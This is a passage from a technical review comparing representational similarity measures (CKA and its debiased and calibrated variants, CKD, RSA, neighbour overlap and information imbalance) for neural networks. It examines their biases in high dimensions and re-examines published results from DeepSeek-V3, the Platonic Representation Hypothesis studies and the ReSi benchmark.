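$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sum_i\sum_a \frac{\lambda_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}}\;\frac{\mu_a}{\sqrt{\sum_b\mu_b^2}}\;M_{ia}$$

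Here λ and μ are the variances along the principal directions of the two representations, up to a constant that cancels. M is 1 if the inputs are ordered and spaced in the same way along direction i of the first representation and direction a of the second, and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. When two networks share a direction, its contribution is proportional to the product of its variances in the two networks, so a direction with a tenth of another's variance in both networks counts a hundredth as much.

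In the 7,000-unit layer with steadily falling variances, the 54 largest directions account for about 99% of the sum of the squared variances. Suppose a second network has the same variances and agrees with the first perfectly on the 6,946 smaller directions but not at all on the 54 largest. With unlimited data, their CKA would be 0.01, whereas it would be 0.99 if they agreed only on the 54 largest.

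Whether that counts as an error depends on what the small directions contain. If they contain noise, it is appropriate to discount them, and Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that gives more weight to large components. But small directions can also hold information that the network uses. Davari and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which removing low-variance components made a representation much less useful for prediction but hardly changed CKA. Debiasing CKA does not change how much weight it gives to each direction.

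### Low scores from recording too few units

Neuroscientists also have to work with a small sample of the neurons in a brain region, so the inner products they compute are noisy estimates of those for the whole region. The numerator multiplies the matrices for two regions together, and their errors cancel on average because they are independent. The denominator multiplies each matrix by itself, so the errors do not cancel. This makes the denominator too large and the score too low, much as measurement error weakens a correlation.

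*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* derives an approximation for the size of this effect. With Q neurons recorded from each region, equally scaled activity and effective dimensions of d_X and d_Y, debiased CKA is on average the true value divided by

$$\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{d_X-1}{Q}\right)\left(1+\frac{d_Y-1}{Q}\right)}$$

In one of the paper's simulations, two populations have identical geometry and 300 dimensions. With 200 neurons sampled from each, the formula gives a debiased CKA of 0.40 instead of 1. Showing more images would not help, because the error comes from sampling too few neurons.

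The error in debiased CKA is proportional to the true score, so it disappears only when the true score is zero. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* mistakenly treats debiased CKA as insensitive to the number of features because it stays at zero for random data, where the true score is zero.

The correction is to leave out the products of each neuron with itself, as the debiased estimator does for inputs. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* tested it on recordings from two monkeys that had viewed thousands of photographs. For two separate sets of electrodes in the same brain region of the same animal, the true CKA should be 1 on average. Ordinary and debiased CKA were both well below 1 and depended heavily on the number of electrodes, while the corrected score was close to 1 even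 with few electrodes. Between the two animals, the corrected score was about 0.6 for V1, an early visual area, and 0.3 for IT, a late one. The corrected score still involves a ratio, so a smaller bias remains.

It is less clear that researchers should use this correction on artificial networks, where they can record every unit. The correction estimates the score for an infinite population of similar units, in which each unit's independent noise would average out. In simulations with a real shared signal, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that the corrected score stayed near its maximum at every width, far above both debiased and calibrated CKA. That score is too high if the noise in a layer is part of what one wants to compare.

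Kang and colleagues use the principal directions to correct for having too few neurons. With few neurons, the patterns that the largest directions make across the inputs stay recognisable, but those of smaller directions mix with one another. The method estimates how much mixing has occurred and reverses it where possible. It assumes that the variances along these directions follow a power law, and it can reliably recover only the leading directions. This is often enough for CKA, because the leading directions largely determine the score, but the method cannot recover agreement in the smaller directions.

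### A distance that has an unbiased estimator

Xiong and colleagues avoid the troublesome ratio altogether. Their Centered Kernel Distance (CKD) uses the same ingredients as CKA but subtracts instead of dividing. If A and B are the two centred kernels (the inner products among all possible inputs, averaged over units), then

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \langle A,A\rangle + \langle B,B\rangle - 2\langle A,B\rangle$$

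where each bracket is the average product of matching entries. All three terms have unbiased estimators, which leave out coinciding inputs and coinciding neurons, and so their sum has one as well.

Xiong and colleagues also bound the variance of the estimate. With M inputs and N_X and N_Y sampled units, it is at most a constant times

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac1M+\frac1{N_X}+\frac1{N_Y}$$

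With 1,000 images and 100 neurons from each region, ε is 0.021. Ten times as many images would reduce it only to 0.0201, while ten times as many neurons would reduce it to 0.003. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise experimenters to use roughly equal numbers of images and neurons.

The bound is dimension-free in the sense that it does not depend on the dimension of the space of possible inputs, such as natural images. The effective dimension of the representations still matters in practice. If every unit has a variance of 1, two unrelated representations with an effective dimension of 1,000 have a squared distance of only 0.002, so even a small absolute error can hide the difference between related and unrelated pairs.

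CKD also lacks CKA's normalisation, so doubling all of one network's activations changes the distance even though the arrangement of the inputs stays the same, and there is no fixed value for unrelated networks. CKD still gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. Xiong and colleagues recommend using several measures together and do not present CKD as a better measure than CKA.

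## Why neighbour ranks keep their resolution in high dimensions

A similarity measure has good resolution if its scores separate strong agreement from weak agreement. Ordinary CKA loses resolution in wide layers, where even unrelated representations can score close to 1. Neighbour measures seem to keep theirs, and the usual explanation combines four premises:

1. Neighbour measures never compare an item with itself.
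2. Ranks discard the scale and spread of the distances.
3. Short distances follow a curved data surface better than long distances do.
4. The chance level depends on the number of neighbours and the number of items, but not on the number of dimensions.

All four explanations hold for at least some data. They differ in how much of the advantage they account for, and some apply equally to debiased CKA.

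### A test with partly shared features

Acevedo and colleagues tested the measures on artificial data with a known degree of similarity. They drew 2,500 items from a Gaussian distribution with p independent components and made a copy that kept only a fraction f of the components. They compared the original with the copy for a range of values of f, with p = 100 and with p = 100,000.

Besides the information imbalance, mutual kNN overlap and CKA, they computed a score from representational similarity analysis (RSA). This score is the Spearman correlation, or the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks, between the distances in one space and the distances in the other, taken over all 3.1 million pairs of different items. RSA therefore also uses ranks, but it ranks the distances between all pairs together, including pairs that are far apart.

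With 100,000 components, CKA was close to 1 even when the copy kept only a small fraction of them. The other three measures still distinguished between small and large fractions.

The CKA result follows from counting terms. Let each component have a variance of 1. An item's inner product with itself is about p in the original and fp in the copy. For two different items, the inner products are sums of p and fp random terms, and all of the copy's terms also appear in the original's sum, so the product of the two sums averages fp. There are n self-comparisons and about n² other comparisons, which makes the numerator of CKA about

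$$n \cdot p \cdot fp + n^2 \cdot fp = nfp\,(n+p)$$

The same counting gives squared sizes of np(n + p) and nfp(n + fp) for the two matrices, and therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \sqrt{\frac{f\,(n+p)}{n+fp}}$$

As the number of items grows, CKA approaches its population value, √f, where f is the fraction of components the copy keeps. If the copy keeps a tenth of them, the population value is 0.32 for any total number of components p. The CKA measured on 2,500 items is also 0.32 when p = 100, but it is 0.91 when p = 100,000.

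Distances between different items avoid this problem because the correlation between squared distances in the original and in the copy does not depend on p. A squared distance in the original is the sum of p squared differences, and the copy's squared distance is the sum of fp of those same terms. Their covariance is proportional to fp, and their variances are proportional to p and fp respectively, so their correlation is fp/√(p · fp) = √f.

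With 100,000 components, the squared distances from any one item to the others are also very nearly jointly normal across the two spaces, again with a correlation of √f. This is enough to calculate what the neighbour measures should give:

| Components kept | CKA | Debiased CKA | RSA | Information imbalance | Overlap at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
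| 50% | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 | below 0.01 | 0.6 |

The information imbalance changes most when the two spaces share little. As the shared fraction rises from 1% to 10%, the imbalance falls by almost half, while the overlap stays close to its chance level of 0.004. From 50% to 90%, the overlap roughly triples, but the imbalance is already close to its minimum. Acevedo and colleagues saw the same pattern in their simulation.

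They also found that the gap between the two directions of the imbalance became small at p = 100,000, although the copy still contained less information than the original. The calculation explains this by using a joint normal distribution with a given correlation, which is symmetric in its two variables, so the two imbalances approach the same value. The imbalance therefore loses most of its ability to show which space contains the other when the data fill this many dimensions.

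### Leaving out self-comparisons

RSA kept its resolution even though most of its 3.1 million pairs are not close neighbours, so a measure evidently does not need to concentrate on short distances to do this. It does not need ranks either, since the plain correlation between squared distances would be 0.32 at f = 0.1, compared with 0.30 for RSA. Debiased CKA, which Acevedo and colleagues did not include, also estimates √f. These measures and the neighbour measures all leave out the comparison of each item with itself. The experiment is good evidence that this omission matters, but it gives no reason to prefer local measures to global ones.

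Replacing inner products with distances would not remove CKA's inflation. Centring the full matrix of squared distances by rows and columns gives the centred inner products multiplied by −2, so CKA computed from squared distances has exactly the same inflation. In the distance matrices, it comes from the zeros on the diagonal. Each item is at distance 0 from itself in both spaces, while all the other distances cluster around some large value, so the n zeros are extreme outliers in the same positions in both matrices.

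Ranking limits the effect of these outliers. If we kept the diagonal and correlated the squared distances of two unrelated representations with p components each, we calculate that the correlation would be about p/(p + 2n), or 0.95 for p = 100,000 and n = 2,500. If we ranked the distances first, it would be about 3/n, or 0.001, because even the most extreme value can only rank first or last. RSA both excludes the diagonal and ranks the distances, and either step would have been enough in this test. The information imbalance has to exclude self-comparisons, since otherwise every item would be its own nearest neighbour in both spaces and every pair of networks would get a perfect score.

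*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* classes RSA as a geometric measure and argues that the chance level of such measures grows with width. In the paper's own simulations, however, RSA's chance level stayed near zero at every width.

Distances grow with dimension, and their spread shrinks relative to their size. Two items in the test are typically 14 apart at p = 100 and 447 apart at p = 100,000, give or take about 1 in both cases. Glielmo and colleagues justify discarding this information by Sklar's theorem, which implies that the joint distribution of the ranks contains all of the dependence between two sets of distances, whatever distribution each set has by itself. But any correlation coefficient also discards the scale and spread, because it subtracts the average and divides by the spread. Ranks have an additional benefit only if one network distorts the distances nonlinearly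 while keeping their order, which can happen in any number of dimensions.

### Curved surfaces

Glielmo and colleagues argue that the information imbalance suits data on "arbitrarily nonlinear" surfaces because it depends only on each point's local neighbourhood. In their tests, it correctly identified the best feature for describing a sinusoidal curve and a spiral wound around an axis. Acevedo and colleagues used a Gaussian cloud, which has no curved surface, so their experiment could not test this idea.

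The idea holds in a constructed example where 1,000 items lie at random along a straight line in space A, and the line is bent into an almost closed circle in space B. Nearly every item keeps its neighbours, so the overlap at k = 10 is above 0.99 and both imbalances are below 0.01. But the longest distances in A become some of the shortest in B, which lowers RSA to 0.75 and linear CKA to 0.43. Debiasing CKA would not help because 0.43 is its population value.

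Placing the circle in a space of 1,000 dimensions would leave all the scores unchanged, because the extra coordinates would be constant. Extra dimensions matter once they contain noise, which affects the short distances most. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each of the 1,000 coordinates. This shifts the squared distances from an item by random amounts of about 0.2. Around 14% of the items lie within a squared distance of 0.2 on the noiseless circle, so the noise largely determines which of them are nearest. We calculate that the overlap at k = 10 falls to about 0.1 and both imbalances rise to about 0.15, whereas RSA and debiased CKA hardly change.

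To test whether curvature explains the advantage of neighbour ranks in high dimensions, an experiment would need data from a surface of known shape. It would also need to compare neighbour measures with RSA and debiased CKA on the same items, because an advantage over ordinary CKA could come from the diagonal of CKA's kernel matrices. If curvature is the cause, the advantage should disappear when the surface is flattened, and shrink as k grows and neighbourhoods include more distant items. Varying the number of noisy dimensions separately would show when the loss of short distances to noise outweighs the benefit of following the curve.

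### The chance level of neighbour overlap

The shuffling argument given earlier shows that unrelated representations have an average overlap of k/(n − 1). This value doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, the distribution of the data or the distance measure, so the premise about chance levels holds.

A chance level independent of d is an advantage over ordinary CKA, but not over debiased CKA or RSA, whose chance levels are about zero at any width. It also doesn't show that a measure has resolution, because it concerns only the scores of unrelated representations. A measure that assigned a random number to every pair of networks would have no resolution, but its chance level would also be independent of d.

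### When all distances are nearly equal

Distance concentration is an old objection to using nearest neighbours at all in high dimensions. In 1999, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* that, under broad conditions, the nearest and farthest points from a query point become almost equally distant as the dimension grows.

Their theorem considers a query point and a fixed number of data points as the number of dimensions grows. It assumes that the distance from the query to a random data point, divided by its average, has a variance that tends to zero. This ratio then tends to 1. Because the number of points is fixed, the smallest and largest ratios also tend to 1. So for any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest point is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest tends to 1.

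The ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest can fall quickly as dimensions are added. Beyer and colleagues simulated a million points with independent, uniformly distributed coordinates. In one dimension, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest, but in 20 dimensions it was only four times as far. They concluded that nearest neighbours can become unstable with as few as 10 to 20 dimensions.

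The usual reply is that real data have far fewer independent directions than coordinates. Beyer and colleagues make this point themselves. When they generated points on a two-dimensional plane inside a space of up to 100 dimensions, the distances behaved as they would in one or two dimensions. For normally distributed data, the effective dimension determines the effect, because the standard deviation of the squared distances, relative to their average, is

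$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{d_{\text{eff}}}}$$

The 7,000-unit layer whose variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on has an effective dimension of 54, so its squared distances vary by about 19% around their average. If all 7,000 directions had the same variance, the squared distances would vary by less than 2%. Beyer and colleagues list this sequence of variances among the cases where distances concentrate. They are right in the limit of infinitely many units, but the distances concentrate extremely slowly as the number of units grows.

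A low effective dimension only partly explains why neighbour ranks keep their resolution, though. The language models that Oskin trained have effective dimensions of roughly ten to seventy, and contrast had already fallen sharply at 20 dimensions in the simulations. Clusters can also help, because if the query lies inside a tight cluster, the other members are clearly closer than everything else. Beyer and colleagues add that the nearest point within the cluster may still mean little. This is an argument for choosing k close to the cluster size when measuring neighbour overlap.

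Low contrast between near and far distances need not make a comparison of two spaces unreliable. In the test with 100,000 components, an item's nearest neighbour is typically at a distance of about 444 and its farthest at about 450, a difference of 1.4%. A neighbour that is barely closer than the farthest item would be of little use in a search for similar images. But the neighbour measures kept their resolution on these data, because the small differences between distances reflect components that the two spaces share.

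Whether neighbour ranks survive noise depends on how large these differences are compared with it. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) warns that when distances concentrate, a small amount of noise is likely to change which points are closest. Noise can change them even more in low dimensions. If we add independent noise to a Gaussian cloud of 2,500 items, with the noise in each component having a tenth of that component's variance, the squared distances from an item before and after have a calculated correlation of 1/1.1, or 0.91, in any number of dimensions. Yet the items keep about half of their ten nearest neighbours with 100,000 components and fewer than a tenth with two, because the plane is so crowded that the noise moves an item past many others. High dimensions are harmful when the signal lies in a few directions and the noise in all of them, as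 with the noisy circle.

### Hubs

High-dimensional data can also contain hubs, items that appear in the neighbour lists of very many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each of 10,000 random points was among the five nearest neighbours of another point. The average count is always five. With normally distributed data in three dimensions, the counts were spread almost symmetrically around that average (skewness 0.12). The skewness rose to 2.1 in 20 dimensions and 19.2 in 100. In 100 dimensions, the largest hubs were on several hundred lists, while other points, called antihubs, were on few or none.

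Hubs tend to lie near the centre of the data. In high dimensions nearly all points are at about the same distance from the centre, but those slightly closer to it are also closer, on average, to the other points. Radovanović and colleagues prove that for normally distributed data this difference in average distance grows with the number of dimensions, once that number is large enough. In a Gaussian cloud with very many dimensions, a third of the variance in the squared distances from an item comes from how far the other items are from the centre. An item two standard deviations closer to the centre than average would therefore appear on about 45 of the 10,000 neighbour lists instead of five.

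*How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality* (2022) notes that hubs can make nearest-neighbour analysis "meaningless". *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026), which is about retrieving documents by the closeness of their vectors, describes hubs as a generic result of high-dimensional geometry.

Radovanović and colleagues found a weaker effect in real data. Across 50 datasets, the skewness of the counts correlated at 0.62 with the number of dimensions and at 0.80 with an estimate of the intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions that the data locally fill. They then shuffled the values of each feature separately, which keeps each feature's distribution but destroys the relations between features, so that the data fill all their dimensions. In one dataset with 617 features and an intrinsic dimension of about 14, this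 raised the skewness from 1.1 to 6.5. Real data also tend to form clusters, with hubs near the cluster centres.

The neighbour measures kept their resolution in the experiment by Acevedo and colleagues, even though the data had no such protection. The data were standard Gaussian, and *GICDM* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, shows that both hubs and antihubs become more common in such data as the dimension grows.

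If the same items are central in two networks, these hubs will appear on many neighbour lists in both, and the overlap will rise even if the networks have little else in common. Subtracting the average and rescaling every vector to length 1 can reduce this effect. Radovanović and colleagues found no marked hubs under cosine distance in simulations with normally distributed data, but they do not expect this to hold for most real data.

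*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that the average overlap of random neighbour lists is k/(n − 1) in any number of dimensions. Neither distance concentration nor hubs can change this average, because a hub in one space is no more likely than any other item to be a hub in an unrelated space. The paper's passing remark that concentration inflates the overlap therefore conflicts with its own proof.

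However, hubs can make chance scores more variable. The overlap between two unrelated spaces is higher than average if their main hubs happen to be the same items, and lower if they are not. For two unrelated Gaussian representations of 1,000 items with very many dimensions, the average overlap at k = 10 is 0.010. By calculation, hubs roughly double its standard deviation, from 0.001 to 0.002. Permutation calibration accounts for this because shuffling the pairing of the items leaves each space's hubs unchanged.

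## Tests on trained networks

Acevedo and colleagues knew how much their two Gaussian representations had in common, because they had made one from the other. Nobody knows the correct score for two trained networks, so when two measures give different scores, judging which is wrong depends on the quality of the outside evidence.

### Translations in DeepSeek-V3

Acevedo and colleagues gave the language model DeepSeek-V3 English sentences of 40 to 80 tokens and their Italian translations. At every layer they computed CKA, mutual kNN overlap and the information imbalance in both directions. They tried three ways of representing a sentence: the vector of its last token, the average of its last 20 token vectors, and those 20 vectors joined end to end.

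For every kind of vector, all the measures showed the closest agreement between the languages in the middle layers. For last-token and averaged vectors, CKA also rose and fell across the layers much as the neighbour measures did. CKA therefore led to the same broad conclusion as neighbour ranks, even though there were more than twice as many dimensions as inputs.

At the last layer, with last-token vectors, CKA was only 0.059. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that CKA detects weak signals poorly. But the overlap at that layer was also low, at 0.031, and they plot the imbalance without giving its value, saying only that it was lower than at the first layer. The published numbers therefore don't show that neighbour ranks detected a signal that CKA missed.

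Both scores need to be compared with their chance levels. If k was 10, as it was for Huh and colleagues, the overlap expected by chance is between 0.003 and 0.01, depending on the number of sentence pairs, n. An overlap of 0.031 would then indicate weak but real agreement. The chance level of CKA is the effective dimension measured on the sample, divided by n − 1. This chance level is unlikely to exceed the CKA score of 0.059, so the effective dimension of these vectors is probably at most about 59 if there were 1,000 pairs, or 177 if there were 3,000. Despite the 7,168 units, inflation can have added no more than a few hundredths to CKA here, though chance could still account for anywhere from hardly any to nearly all of the score.

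Low scores are to be expected at this point in the network, so a low CKA may be correct. The model uses the last token's final vector to predict the next token, which is usually a different word in English and Italian. Acevedo and colleagues themselves remark that the layers nearest the input and the output must hold more language-specific information.

In the early layers, however, CKA was very high for the joined vectors, which have 143,360 dimensions, although both neighbour measures showed little agreement. The formula for CKA's chance level supports the suspicion that the extremely high dimension caused this discrepancy, and it also suggests why the discrepancy did not appear when the same 20 vectors were averaged.

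Suppose that the vectors at different positions in a sentence are uncorrelated and have the same covariance eigenvalues. Joining 20 of them repeats every eigenvalue 20 times, so the effective dimension becomes

$$\frac{\left(20\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{20\sum_i\lambda_i^2} = 20\,d_{\text{eff}}$$

Averaging them instead divides every eigenvalue by 20, which leaves the effective dimension unchanged. If a single position had an effective dimension of 100, two unrelated sets of 1,000 vectors would have a CKA of about 0.09 if the vectors were averaged and about 0.67 if they were joined.

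Token vectors are nearly unrelated only in the early layers. Acevedo and colleagues measured how well the last token's vector predicts the vectors of earlier tokens. In the first few layers, that vector carried almost no information about a token five places back. Deeper in the network, token vectors predicted one another better, so joining them there should add fewer new dimensions. This would explain why CKA was inflated particularly in the early layers.

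Shuffling the translations would test the explanation directly, but Acevedo and colleagues report only the imbalance for shuffled pairs, not CKA. If CKA in the early layers stayed high after the shuffle, the high scores would not be due to shared meaning, and debiasing should lower them. Debiasing could also only lower the last layer's score of 0.059, so it would not correct that score if it is already too low.

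(They find fault with the overlap as well. Its highest values were roughly 0.1 for last-token vectors, 0.4 for averaged vectors and 0.2 for joined ones, and they argue that it underestimates agreement because a neighbour that slips from place k to place k + 1 counts as lost. That is a matter of how fine a scale one wants.)

The imbalance also differed by direction on trained networks. Acevedo and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3's vectors for image captions with vectors for the images from DINOv2, a vision model. At the best layer, the imbalance was about 0.10 from captions to images and 0.30 from images to captions. They interpret this gap as a sign that the language model's representation is more informative. The captions may have contributed to the gap, since each one combined five people's descriptions of the same image.

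### A measure chosen for its trend

Work on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis prefers neighbour-based measures for a different reason. Huh and colleagues measured how much neighbours overlapped among 78 vision models and found that models that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks had more similar representations. They then compared language models with vision models on Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear.

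They set CKA aside because it showed a very weak trend and, in their view, defined alignment very strictly. This was a sensible reason to use another measure in an exploratory study, but it isn't evidence that the other measure is more accurate. Researchers who choose a measure because it shows convergence can't then count that convergence as evidence for the measure.

The choice also had little to do with high dimensions. Huh and colleagues were dissatisfied with CKA because its trend was too weak. High dimensions should have made the trend stronger, because more capable models tend to be wider and wider layers inflate CKA.

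### The trend after calibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeats the experiment with scores calibrated against shuffled pairings. It compares 12 language models with 17 vision models (204 pairs) on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The representations have between about 0.2 and 8 times as many dimensions as there are inputs. As in the original study, the score for two models is the highest over all pairs of their layers, and the calibration accounts for taking this maximum.

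The paper then correlates each measure's scores with the capability of the language models:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual kNN overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The correlation of 0.86 for uncalibrated linear CKA and the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues reported can both be right, because a score that rises slightly with each improvement in capability has a shallow slope but a high correlation.

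According to the paper, the convergence in CKA largely disappears after calibration. But a correlation of 0.45 remains, and the 204 pairs involve only 12 language models. Treating those 12 as the sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.8, which is compatible with either no trend or a strong one. The correlation also pools all the vision models, so calibration could have lowered it partly by increasing the differences between them, without flattening the trend for any one vision model. However, the paper's plots for separate families do look flat.

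The result for debiased CKA is harder to understand. Its correlation was still 0.65 before calibration, and calibration removed it entirely. Calibration should have had little effect, because debiased scores for shuffled pairs should already be close to zero. With 1,024 well-behaved inputs, even the highest shuffled score over a thousand pairs of layers should be only about 0.01 by calculation. Subtracting so little can't erase a trend unless the scores themselves are tiny. A few extreme inputs might make the shuffled scores vary more. Until someone explains the difference between 0.45 and −0.01, it is hard to say how much of a trend a properly corrected CKA has.

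CKA did detect similarity in these data. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, most with a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles allow. The measures differ in whether similarity grows with capability.

The trend that remains after calibration shows that the overlap detects convergence better than CKA only if the networks really do converge, and in a way that CKA should register. Calibration rules out chance but can't establish either condition, and the paper acknowledges that representational similarity has no ground-truth scale. Capable networks may come to agree on which inputs are close neighbours while their broad layouts remain as different as before, in which case both measures are right.

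*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* favours this interpretation and proposes an "Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis", according to which networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. Alternatively, the networks might converge more fully, and CKA might miss this because the agreement lies in directions with little variance. The correlations don't distinguish between these possibilities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues more generally that a rising score implies convergence only in the relations that the measure compares.

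CKNNA, in the last row of the table, uses the sizes of similarities, as CKA does, but only for items that are near neighbours in both spaces. Its trend survived as completely as that of the overlap. This suggests that looking only at close neighbours does more to preserve the trend than replacing distances with ranks. The evidence is imperfect, because CKNNA still uses ranks to decide which items count as neighbours.

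The results for different values of k also fit a local explanation. The overlap kept rising across the whole range of language models at k = 10, but levelled off among the larger models at k = 100, where the neighbourhood covers about a tenth of the dataset.

One could try to make CKA more local by using a narrow RBF kernel. With the narrowest width in the paper, the raw scores were close to 1 and the calibrated scores close to 0, and most pairs were no longer significant. The paper concludes that the networks don't agree on exact distances between neighbours. But CKA with so narrow a kernel carries little information in high dimensions, so it might have missed such agreement.

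The paper also compared video and language models on 1,024 videos and their descriptions. Calibrated CKA again showed no trend with the capability of the language model. The overlap did show a trend, but only for the larger video models. The smaller video models agreed poorly with every language model.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can train networks to differ in known ways, which gives them something closer to a right answer for judging similarity measures. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on this idea, covers 24 similarity measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. The measures include Jaccard overlap and rank similarity, but not the information imbalance or mutual kNN overlap.

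Three of the six tests used groups of networks trained under different conditions. In one, the groups differed in how many of the training labels were random. In another, they differed in how often an artificial cue in the data indicated the correct label. In the third, they differed in the amount of data augmentation (altered copies of the training inputs). A good measure should score two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups.

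A fourth test compares layers within a single network and checks whether neighbouring layers are rated as more similar than distant ones. The other two tests compare networks that differ only in their random seed. One checks whether pairs with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy, and the other checks whether they differ more in their predictions for individual inputs.

The benchmark ranks the measures in each domain by their typical performance over all tests, architectures and datasets. A rank of 1 is best and 24 is worst:

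| Measure | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Rank similarity | 6 | 14 | 7 |
| Second-order cosine similarity | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| Linear CKA | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 3 | 2 | 2 |

No measure performed best in every domain. All three neighbour measures did better than CKA on graphs but worse on language. In vision, Jaccard overlap ranked first among all 24 measures, and CKA was slightly behind rank similarity.

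Distance correlation had the most consistent results in the table, and it uses neither ranks nor neighbourhoods. It is essentially the square root of CKA computed from plain distances instead of inner products. Its performance is evidence against any general claim that a good measure has to be local.

The domain ranks hide a lot of variation. Klabunde and colleagues give detailed scores for one network and dataset per domain. These include the language model BERT on the sentiment of film reviews and the image classifier ResNet18 on 100 classes of photographs. For the tests of accuracy, predictions and layer order, the scores are correlations. For the three tests with groups of networks, the scores measure how well similarity separates pairs within a group from pairs across groups, with a maximum of 1.

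| Test | BERT, Jaccard | BERT, CKA | ResNet18, Jaccard | ResNet18, CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.17 | −0.06 | −0.11 | 0.36 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Random labels | 0.35 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Artificial cues | 0.64 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Order of layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

For ResNet18, CKA did at least as well as Jaccard overlap on five of the six tests, although Jaccard overlap leads across the vision domain. For BERT, Jaccard overlap did at least as well as CKA on four, although CKA leads in language. Choosing a measure by its domain ranking could therefore easily give a researcher the weaker one for a particular network.

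The benchmark also provides little evidence about the effect of high dimensions. Each test compares networks of one architecture, so their layers have the same width, and inflation should raise CKA by a similar amount for every pair. This shared increase narrows the gaps between scores but doesn't change their order, and the tests depend only on order. Inflation could affect the results if the groups differed in effective dimension, as networks trained on random labels might. Testing the claim about high dimensions would require comparing pairs of different widths, or reducing the number of inputs while keeping the networks the same.

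Klabunde and colleagues add that they can't fully control what a network learns. Two networks that behave identically may still work differently inside, and a measure that correctly detected the difference would score lower. All the tests except the one on layer order use only the last hidden layer, and none compares different kinds of data, such as images and captions.

### The source of a repeated claim

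Some recent papers treat it as established that the imbalance works better than CKA. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) uses the imbalance partly because it "has been found to work better than CKA in deep networks", and cites two earlier studies for this.

*Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* (Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni, 2023) applied 12 estimators of intrinsic dimension to three language models with layers of 1,024 to 4,096 units, and obtained estimates of around ten. Texts that were harder for a model to predict tended to have representations with a higher intrinsic dimension, and the model took longer to adapt to them in further training. The methods the paper describes include neither the imbalance nor CKA. We also can't infer from the low intrinsic dimension how inflated CKA would be on these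 models, since a curved surface with few intrinsic dimensions can have a much higher effective dimension.

Mahaut and Baroni may have had a later paper in mind. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found that five language models pass through a phase of high intrinsic dimension, during which the models' representations predict one another. According to Acevedo and colleagues, this work did use the imbalance, on the last-token vectors of identical texts. Its abstract includes the finding that the models agree in this phase, but no comparison with CKA.

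The other study that Mahaut and Baroni cite is an earlier version of the paper by Acevedo and colleagues, which does bear on the claim. The current version's evidence consists of the Gaussian simulations, in which ordinary CKA clearly failed, and the English–Italian comparison in DeepSeek-V3. That comparison covers one model and one language pair, and the measures mostly agree.

Acevedo and colleagues write that their simulations agree with two other papers that found neighbourhood measures preferable in high dimensions. In the first, Huh and colleagues chose the overlap because of the trend it showed. The second, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tests the overlap and related measures but not the imbalance, and it treats CKA and the overlap as measures of different things.

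*Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar statement, describing the imbalance as robust for representations on high-dimensional surfaces and citing only Acevedo and colleagues. The studies are not independent. Marco Baroni is an author of all five papers in this chain that use the imbalance, recommend it or are cited in its support, and Alessandro Laio, who helped to develop it, is an author of three. The claim may still be right, but separate groups have not confirmed it as often as the number of citations might suggest.

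Mahaut and Baroni found some evidence that the imbalance reflects real differences between layers. In ConvNeXt, an image classifier, the imbalance jumped up and down from one layer to the next instead of changing gradually. They then trained simple classifiers on each layer's vectors to recognise particular kinds of object. For many kinds, accuracy also jumped between layers, far more than in two of the other models. These classifiers don't use neighbour ranks, so they are a separate check on the imbalance. CKA might have shown the same jumps, but Mahaut and Baroni didn't compute it for these layers.

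## What neighbour agreement fails to show

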